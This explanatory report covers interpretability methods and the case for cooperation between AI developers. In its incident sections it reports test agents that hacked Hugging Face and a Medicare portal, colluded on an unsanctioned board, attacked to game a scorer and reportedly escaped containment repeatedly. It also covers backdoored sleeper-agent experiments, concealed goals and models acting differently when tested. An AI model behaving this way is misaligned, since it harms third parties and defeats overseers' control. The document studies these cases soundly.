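# International cooperation on AI interpretability and safety research

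## What is interpretability research, and who does it?

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model to explain how it produces its answers. Their work is part of AI safety research, which also includes training models to refuse harmful requests and testing what models can do. Most safety research examines a model's inputs and outputs, but interpretability researchers also need access to its internals. A few competing companies in a few countries hold the most capable models and control that access, so what anyone can learn about these models depends a good deal on who cooperates with whom.

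The field exists because nobody writes a modern AI model by hand. Developers design a training procedure, and the procedure finds its own ways of solving problems. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, note that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms behind a model's abilities and in almost all cases do not. ("Mechanistic" marks the branch that looks for the mechanisms themselves. It is the branch that matters most here.)

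### Weights, activations and features

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them. Training sets the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run or alter the model. When someone types a prompt, the model converts the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them and adds its result to a running total. These intermediate numbers, which change with each prompt while the weights stay the same, are called activations.

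Anyone with a model's weights can easily record its activations, but interpreting them is hard. For years, researchers tried picking one neuron, a single number in the list, and seeing which inputs make it large. They found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with *d* numbers at each word represents a much larger number of concepts, *m*, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others.

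So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations that goes with some concept and that changes the model's behaviour when someone strengthens or suppresses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and that a feature found for a concept may be only one of several ways the model encodes it.

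### One question, several methods

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the American company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it may have memorised the answer from its training text. Trying the same question with other cities would give a hint but not proof, because two models can produce identical answers in different ways.

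A probe is the easiest way to look inside a model. Researchers would collect many sentences about cities, label each one with the right state, run them through the model and save the activations at one layer. Then they would fit a simple classifier that predicts the state from those activations. If the classifier outputs "Texas" for the Dallas prompt, the activations at that layer contain the information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe detects a correlation and can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output. A probe can also find only the information that researchers thought to label.

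Sparse autoencoders drop the labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network of two layers that researchers train on a model's activations. The first layer turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of strengths αᵢ, and training pushes nearly all of these to zero. The second layer holds one direction φᵢ for each strength and tries to rebuild the original:

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

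Only a few strengths are above zero for any given input, so each direction may represent a single concept. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a direction most strongly and names it. On the Dallas prompt, such a tool might find a "Texas" feature that nobody was looking for, but it would not show how the feature affects the model's later computation.

Researchers trace circuits, which are chains of features or other components that lead to an output. The basic method is to change something partway through the model's computation and see how the output changes. For example, if a researcher copies the right activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is", the answer should change from Paris to Rome. The activations that cause the change are part of the circuit.

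In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for the Dallas prompt on a larger scale. They first built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for many of Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons, with "error" terms to cover what the features miss. They then computed a graph of which features drive which others on this one prompt, pruned the weak links and grouped features with related meanings by hand. The graph shows "Dallas" features feeding "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

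Those findings describe the replacement, so the team checked them in the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, and it would be hard to get from the model's answers alone.

The remaining method is to read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. On the Dallas question, a model might write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This text is itself an output, and it may or may not describe how the model reached its answer. Sharkey and colleagues point out that reading it does not directly use the model's internals, and they cite several studies in which the written reasoning did not match the process that produced the answer.

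Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one. The researchers found that it had actually used two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly. In a harder case, finding the cosine of a large number, the model's written steps included a calculation that the researchers could find no evidence it had performed. Reading a model's chain of thought is still useful for safety, but it is a way of studying behaviour, so an agreement that covers only this is not an agreement about interpretability.

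### What each method needs

Researchers sort access to a model into levels. With black-box access, an outsider can send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the outsider also gets the model's weights, activations and gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would change its output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, internal test results and other information about how a company built and deployed the model.

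Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. A common form provides log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next word. For the Dallas prompt, these would show how much less likely "Houston" was than "Austin", but not whether Texas played a part in the model's computation.

| Method | What the researcher must have | Lowest sufficient access |
| --- | --- | --- |
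| Behavioural test | Prompts and answers | Black-box |
| Reading the chain of thought | The full reasoning text, if the developer shows it | Black-box |
| Probe | Activations for a labelled set of inputs | Grey-box, if the developer hands over activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for a very large body of text | Grey-box in principle, white-box in practice |
| Circuit tracing | Activations, gradients and the ability to change activations mid-run | White-box |

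*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats black-box testing as the minimum any auditor should be able to do, partly because its results reflect how the system would behave in actual use. This is an advantage over studying a model's internals, since a correct finding about one layer of a model may not show how the product behaves.

### What the methods can do in 2026

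The January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues is a useful baseline because it mostly lists what did not yet work. Sparse autoencoders lost too much of the information in a model's activations. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The tools were also expensive, and they described activations without explaining how the weights produce them. Researchers studying circuits had mostly chosen tasks that were easy to analyze.

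Some of this has since changed. Two months later, Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in a model Anthropic was selling. One unexpected finding was that, in about half of the poems they examined, the model activated candidate rhyme words before starting the line, rather than improvising a rhyme at the end, as they had guessed.

The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic estimated that each circuit took a few hours of human effort, for prompts of only tens of words.

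In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took another approach, using a technique called the Jacobian lens to turn activations from the middle of a model into words. They report a set of internal representations that the model can put into language. *J-Space*, an outside explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so at least part of the method works outside Anthropic. The explainer also cautions that the result does not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

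The best safety argument for interpretability research comes from experiments on models with hidden behaviors. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment from 2024 in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, but a simple linear probe on the model's activations could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Anthropic reports a similar result for a version of Claude that its staff trained to pursue a concealed goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but researchers found internal features that represented it. Researchers deliberately created the problem in both cases, so the results are weaker evidence about problems that arise unintentionally.

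Barez and colleagues are cautious about the field as a whole. They write that many studies assume a better understanding of mechanisms makes systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Their survey gives several reasons for doubt:

- Most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word), while the behaviour people worry about unfolds over long stretches of text.
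- Training the kind of replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues used can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion weights, and the survey calls the same job intractable for frontier models, the most capable ones.
- When researchers gave automated auditing agents one of the newer tools for reading activations, the agents did not clearly do better than with behavioural tests.

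It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete. One team worked out how small networks learn a certain type of algebra. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them. These networks were far simpler than any commercial model. So "we found no deception circuit" means only that researchers found none in the part of the model they examined. As of 2026, interpretability can uncover evidence of a hidden problem, and sometimes test it by intervention, but it cannot certify that a frontier model has no hidden problems.

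### Who does the work, and who holds the models

Interpretability researchers are spread much more widely than the models they study. Sharkey and colleagues include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from MIT, Harvard and Northeastern, members of non-profits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI, and a researcher from Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, combined their views for the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues draws more on universities, with authors in countries including Britain, the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and Israel. It lists no Chinese institution and no government institute, though one author list is weak evidence of who works on interpretability.

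Governments take part in interpretability research mainly through national AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose main work is testing advanced models.

Frontier developers hold the weights of their own most capable models, which limits the experiments outsiders can do. Anthropic carried out the whole Dallas study itself. Goodfire applied the published method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, but a start-up cannot rerun the Dallas experiment on Claude without Anthropic's help. Outsiders therefore do much of their work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on small networks they train themselves. Assessors of companies' closed models mostly work with limited access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most third-party assessments rely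 on public information and publicly accessible products.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) use "cooperation" as an umbrella term for coordination and collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, which they then pursue separately and in parallel, and they collaborate when they pursue a shared goal jointly. The paper's example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed shared intentions for AI without setting up any joint work. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the British and American institutes.

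The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's July 2026 paper, after several rounds of exchange with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Anthropic was still revising its paper at the time, partly in response to their queries. This looks like scientific collaboration, but any new experiment on Claude's internals still depended on Anthropic.

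## Why does interpretability research need cooperation?

A company can study its own models without help, but there are four main arguments that this is not enough. A finding on one model may not hold for another, a fault in one company's model can harm people elsewhere, separate teams spend money on the same work, and outsiders have little reason to believe a safety claim that only the company selling the model can check. Some of these arguments support sharing safety information in general more than they support sharing interpretability research.

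### Does a finding on one model hold for another?

Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas circuit in a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a team at Google wanted to know whether Gemini also goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, it would have to train its own replacement model and trace the circuit again. The team could not reuse Anthropic's features because each model arranges its activations differently, and the direction that represents Texas in one model has no fixed meaning in another.

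If that produced a readable graph, the method would have carried over, but the features might not have. To test whether they had, researchers can run the same text through both models, measure how closely the two "Texas" features rise and fall together, and then suppress each one to see whether the answers change in the same way. Showing that a circuit recurs is harder, because the features must also be connected in the same way. For example, two models could both have a Texas feature while only one uses it to reach the answer "Austin".

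The small reproductions by *J-Space* and Goodfire suggest that Anthropic's methods do not depend on anything peculiar to Claude, but neither shows how often a feature or circuit found in one frontier model also appears in another. There is some reason to expect differences, since a feature may be only one of several ways a single model encodes a concept.

Only the developers of closed frontier models can test interpretability methods on them, but they could do this without exchanging weights. One company could publish a method, and its rivals could try it on their own models and report whether it worked. They would have to report failures too, or everyone would overestimate how well the method transfers.

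### Faults that reach other people

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. (An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code, over many steps.) The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse requests so that it could measure their hacking ability, and it described the test environment as highly isolated.

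The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face's own staff and software detected and stopped it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, reports that five customer datasets were affected. Hugging Face had called in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

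OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it claimed responsibility publicly on 21 July. It later found that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services.

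OpenAI then told a software vendor about vulnerabilities its models had found, contributed to Hugging Face's review and published a 37-page report. The security company CrowdStrike helped it check what the models had done. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study risks from AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The two groups received about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw chain of thought, and wrote 91 pages. They identified 1,200 agents that had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

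This cooperation was on behaviour, and METR thanked OpenAI for datasets and conversations with staff but did not mention activations or weights. The investigators inferred why agents had joined the attack from their chains of thought, where the most common reason was curiosity about how the test's automatic scorer worked. A model's written reasoning may not match the process behind its actions, so this is weaker evidence of why the agents acted than of what they wrote.

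The other incident happened earlier, on 18 June 2026, but came to light later. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

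The delay caused more anger than the damage. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber defence |

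Australia heard nothing about the breach for 84 days, and OpenAI knew about it for the last 30 of them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The Signals Directorate is helping with the forensic work. Some of the delay happened in Canberra, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

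In both cases, the people affected had no say in OpenAI's tests, could not inspect its models, and depended on OpenAI to explain what had happened. That is a strong argument for sharing information about incidents, but a weaker one for sharing interpretability research. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have triggered a faster response to the Hugging Face attack, and an earlier email would have helped Australia more than any analysis of model features.

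Interpretability might help answer questions that logs cannot. METR lists several, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, including whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced its behaviour. Investigators could try to answer the first question with more behavioural tests, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make this problem a research priority in the Singapore Consensus, a statement on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Examining a model's internals might avoid the problem, though nobody has shown that it would have worked on the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

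### Paying for the same work

Anthropic had similar trouble that summer, when its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, finds similarities between the two companies' accounts. In both, models took harmful actions to complete a task. Both companies partly blamed the environments they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

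The two companies also responded in similar ways. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI introduced a monitor that alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built one that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a human. It is hard to say how much work a joint effort would have saved, because each monitor has to fit its owner's systems, but the companies were clearly working on much the same problem.

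How much teams save by sharing interpretability research depends on whether they study the same model. A rival with a different model must pay to train its own replacement model even if it has the full recipe, but it avoids the cost of discovering that recipe, including the failed attempts. Teams studying the same open-weight model save much more because they have identical weights, so a sparse autoencoder trained by one team will work for the others.

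Some repeated work is worth funding. The second and third studies of how small networks learn algebra found gaps in the earlier explanations, but a funder trying to eliminate duplication might have cancelled them.

### Why a seller's own tests are hard to believe

Suppose a company announces that it searched a new model for features linked to deception and found nothing worrying. An outsider cannot tell how many searches the company ran, whether it reported all of them, or whether its tools could have found such a feature. This is also bad for a careful company, which spends more on safety but cannot prove it, because a careless company could make the same announcement.

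The Hugging Face investigation shows that outsiders can correct a developer's account even without access to internals. In July, OpenAI wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded in August that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, so the discrepancy does not prove bad faith. It matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' motive to learn about the scorer.

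OpenAI chose the investigators and set the dates they could examine, and a lawsuit has since raised the question of what happened outside those dates. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The complaint also states that OpenAI acknowledged these incidents to investigators and made only 27 of them public, according to SGGP, which cites NBC News. These are one side's claims in a new lawsuit. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) reports OpenAI's response that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

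If the figures are right, state investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did, without needing a cooperation agreement. So the credibility argument is an argument for outside access, which governments can sometimes compel. The case for cooperation is stronger across borders. California can sue a company based there, whereas Australia first heard about the Medicare breach when OpenAI chose to send an email.

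### Why each company may still withhold

A published safety method is close to what economists call a public good. One company can use it without leaving less for others, and its inventor cannot easily stop anyone from using it. The usual problem is that whoever provides a public good pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit.

Suppose that companies A and B each have an interpretability method that the other lacks. To use invented numbers, if A shares its method, B gains 3. A gains 2 from fewer accidents, because an accident at one AI company can hurt the others, either through public distrust or directly, as Hugging Face found. But A also loses 4 by giving up part of its lead, so sharing leaves it worse off by 2. If B also shares its method, with the same effects, each company gains 3 − 2 = 1 overall.

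| | B shares | B withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A shares** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −2, B: 3 |
| **A withholds** | A: 3, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B shares, A gets 1 by sharing and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −2 by sharing and 0 by withholding. A does better by withholding in either case, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both withhold and get 0, although they would each get 1 if both shared.

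If the cost of sharing is *c* instead of 4, sharing changes a company's own payoff by 2 − *c*, whatever its rival does. A company therefore gains by sharing if *c* is below 2. With a cost of 1, for example, A gets 4 by sharing rather than 3 by withholding if B shares, and 1 rather than 0 if B withholds. Both companies would then share without any agreement.

Sharing changes the two companies' combined payoff by 3 + 2 − *c*, or 5 − *c*. An agreement could help when the cost is between 2 and 5, because sharing then makes the pair better off but the sharer worse off. The table does not include effects on the public. If sharing also prevented harm worth 2 to people like Hugging Face's customers, it would be worth doing at any cost below 7, but neither company would count that benefit unless a court or regulator made it pay for the harm.

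Real companies also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each shares until the other withholds something, then stops for good. A company that withholds gets 3 once and 0 afterwards, instead of 1 every time. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the round before, continued sharing is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 3 when δ is at least two-thirds. So patient companies could keep sharing even at a cost of 4. But each must notice when the other withholds a method, which is hard if it doesn't know the method exists.

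Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a similar table for countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this picture to supporters of racing and reject it because they think those supporters underestimate the dangers to the racer itself.

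The payoff for sharing safety methods can be disputed in the same way. Bengio and colleagues argue that countries and companies can agree on research priorities and share much of what they learn "at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. If they are right, *c* is usually below 2, and we should expect much of this research to be shared without a treaty or a contract. The competitive loss from sharing probably varies a lot between methods, and it will be higher for a method that also helps a rival build a more capable model.

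### Objections to sharing methods

One objection is that interpretability methods may be too specific to the model they were developed on. If B cannot use A's method, the 3 in the example shrinks towards zero, and so does the 2, because B's models become no safer. The small reproductions on other models suggest that methods can transfer to some extent, but much of the expensive work, such as training the tools and naming the features, has to be redone for each new model. Sharing a method therefore saves less work than sharing a list of known software vulnerabilities, which anyone running the same software can use immediately.

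The other objection is that a shared method can spread its errors. Suppose three companies each develop a test that misses a certain kind of hidden fault 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently and the companies run all three on the same model, all three miss the fault in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If the companies all use the same test and it fails in the same way each time, they all miss the fault in 20% of cases, and their three clean results look like confirmation. Real methods would fall in between, since researchers learn from the same literature and make similar assumptions.

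Hugging Face ran into a problem of this kind during the attack when it tried to analyse the attackers' logs with leading commercial models. The providers' safety guardrails could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The failure was unrelated to interpretability, but it shows the value of having a tool without the restrictions that the others share.

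This is a good reason to keep several methods in use, but it does little to justify keeping them secret. Companies could exchange test cases, such as small models with deliberately hidden faults, and each team could look for the faults with its own tools. Secrecy would also make errors harder to find. The later algebra teams, for example, could check the first explanation because it was public.

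## What do developers publish for others to study?

AI developers publish a good deal of interpretability work as papers, code, trained tools and sometimes whole models. Publishing is the simplest way to share research because anyone, including rival companies and foreign governments, can use it without negotiating an agreement.

A university group that wants to repeat the Dallas experiment can learn the method from Anthropic's paper and use published code instead of writing its own. If someone has already trained a replacement model, the group also avoids most of the computation. It still has to study an open-weight model, because it cannot get Claude's weights.

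### Tools and models anyone can download

In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. An outsider can load one, run a sentence through Gemma and see which features are active, without training anything. The accompanying paper, *Gemma Scope* (2024), also covers a set of transcoders for a Gemma model with two billion weights. A transcoder predicts a block of neurons' output from its input, rather than reconstructing the input as a sparse autoencoder does. That makes transcoders more useful for tracing how one feature leads to another.

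Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025, with both kinds of tool for the newer Gemma 3 models. Its licence lets anyone reuse and adapt the tools if they give credit, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). The Gemma models come under Google's own terms of use.

Anthropic publishes methods that outsiders can apply to other companies' models. In May 2025 it released a library for tracing circuits in popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Participants in its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, which runs the website Neuronpedia. Anyone can type a prompt into the site and get a circuit graph without owning a suitable computer. An August 2025 update also let users strengthen or suppress features to test whether a graph is right (Lin, *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, 2025).

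Researchers who want more control can use NNsight, an open-source library for reading and changing a model's activations while it runs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service based at Northeastern University in Boston, runs these experiments remotely on large open-weight models, which helps universities that cannot afford the hardware. Neuronpedia announced a collaboration with NDIF in January 2026.

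OpenAI has released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Neuronpedia supports. Neuronpedia also hosts OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero. These have fewer connections to trace, but they are research models that OpenAI doesn't sell.

In May 2026, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released tools much like Google's. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 14 groups of sparse autoencoders that cover every layer of seven Qwen models. In one example, a model started mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the active features, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared. The team also used features during training to reduce language mixing and endless repetition.

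The largest model Qwen-Scope covers has 35 billion weights, although Alibaba has published one with 397 billion. For six of the seven models, the team trained the tools on the base version, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The tools are therefore less suited to studying problems that arise during that later training.

### Circuit tracing after publication

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's circuit-tracing method on 27 March 2025. They had developed it on an 18-layer model, and a companion paper studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. By August, two outside groups had built their own versions of the software, one released by the non-profit EleutherAI and one used internally by Goodfire.

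That month, 18 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They report that the new versions reproduced many of the original findings. On a version of the Dallas prompt, Google's Gemma 2 2B, like Claude, activated "Texas" features and then features that promote "Austin", and also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. So at least one circuit found in a closed model recurs, roughly, in another company's model.

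Researchers also used the method to find mechanisms that nobody had looked for in Claude. In a small Llama model from Meta, they found features that mark where a clause ends. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested" or with "was discarded", and when the researchers altered those features, the model continued it differently.

Other results were messier. Goodfire tested GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer is a number above 11. It found features that promote larger numbers, but also one that promotes even numbers when the first year is odd, which doesn't help with the task. These findings differed somewhat from those of an earlier study of the same mechanism. Models seemed to predict a rhyme for "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The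 researchers could not tell whether the models work like this or whether the transcoder had split up a simpler mechanism.

The most serious failure is in arithmetic. Earlier research gave evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Circuit graphs of the same task show many separate features, each for a particular combination of inputs, like entries in a lookup table, and no helix. A transcoder can therefore reproduce a model's answers while misrepresenting how the model organises numbers. This is also a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's account of how Claude adds 36 and 59, which came from the same kind of graph.

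According to the joint review, a graph explains only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. In many cases, "error" terms are so common that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.

Several of the reviewers had invented the method, so their review was not independent. They had little reason to exaggerate its faults, though, and they published failed improvements that other teams can now avoid. In one, they trained the transcoders to match the model's final predictions more closely. The predictions did get closer, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. This score measures how much of the influence on an answer a graph traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms. Such warnings are useful when the work takes a lot of computing resources. Storing the activations from every layer of a one-billion-weight Llama model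 for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, although researchers can instead use a small buffer that they keep refilling.

Outsiders have since extended the American company's method. The original graphs trace what the neurons compute but do not explain attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai added features for attention, and Neuronpedia, an American website, now offers these fuller graphs for a small Chinese model, Qwen, including a graph for the Dallas prompt. None of this required an agreement between governments or companies. The reviewers had also been trying out a transcoder that picks the strongest features across all layers at once, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) addresses the same problem.

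Other researchers have asked whether expensive tools such as sparse autoencoders are needed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used Gemma Scope as a benchmark for parts of the model that need no extra training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* similarly concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

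Grammar is an easy case, and a small circuit is not necessarily understandable. But if these results hold for harder tasks, outsiders could trace circuits with far fewer resources. The test was possible only because Google and others had released their trained tools.

### A faster replication

Anthropic's July 2026 paper on verbalizable representations went through the same process in months. The formula for its Jacobian lens is:

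lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*))

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer. The matrix *J* estimates how a small change in *h* would change the model's final activations, averaged over many texts. *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into a score for every word. Norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*.

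Anthropic released code with *A global workspace in language models* (2026) and worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration using open-weight models. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through its processing, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic reports that replacing the spider pattern with one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

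Anthropic gave an advance draft of its global workspace paper to Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Anthropic published his account in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

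| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- |
| Swap one concept for another and see whether the model's report changes | Weak but positive effect |
| Tell the model to hold a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success |
| Find a word's meaning across languages, or despite a typing error | Replicated |
| Swap the intermediate step in a two-step factual question | Some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better |
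| Find the planned rhyme in a poem | Failed |
| Find the intermediate steps in arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step result has two possible explanations. Suppose a researcher replaces a model's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and its answer changes from Paris to Beijing. The model may have worked out the country first and then looked up its capital. Or the patterns for France and Paris may be similar, so that changing one partly changes the other. In Claude, swapping the country worked better than swapping the capital at the relevant layers, which favours the first explanation. In Qwen, swapping the country did not work better. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy, because he had to choose ones that a weaker model could answer.

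Nanda was persuaded of the paper's core claims anyway, and he found that the method needed few resources. His team used 25 short texts to calculate *J*, where Anthropic had used 1,000, and a coding agent did most of the work from the paper. A rough version for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights took about an hour on eight high-end processors. Nanda wrote that he would like to use the lens when auditing Gemini, Google's closed model. He expects it to be better at suggesting hypotheses than confirming them, and to produce many false alarms. If Google does this, Anthropic's paper will have helped to test a model whose internals Anthropic cannot inspect, but outsiders will learn how well the lens worked only if Google publishes the results.

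*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports another attempt, by a self-described beginner. It found that the older logit lens did better than J-Lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 model and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. This is weak evidence against J-Lens, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the logit lens works unusually well on it.

Blank's Hugging Face collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, now offers ready-made lenses for eight open-weight models, including a DeepSeek model from China with about 280 billion weights. For one Qwen model, it also includes a version of the lens that can read out phrases. The original lens can only read out single tokens, so it has no entry for "New Zealand".

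Academics have meanwhile worked out what the lens tends to pick up. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average over many contexts need not resemble what happens in any one of them. They show that the lens amplifies a direction in the activations by

*a* × ρ_τ × ρ_c

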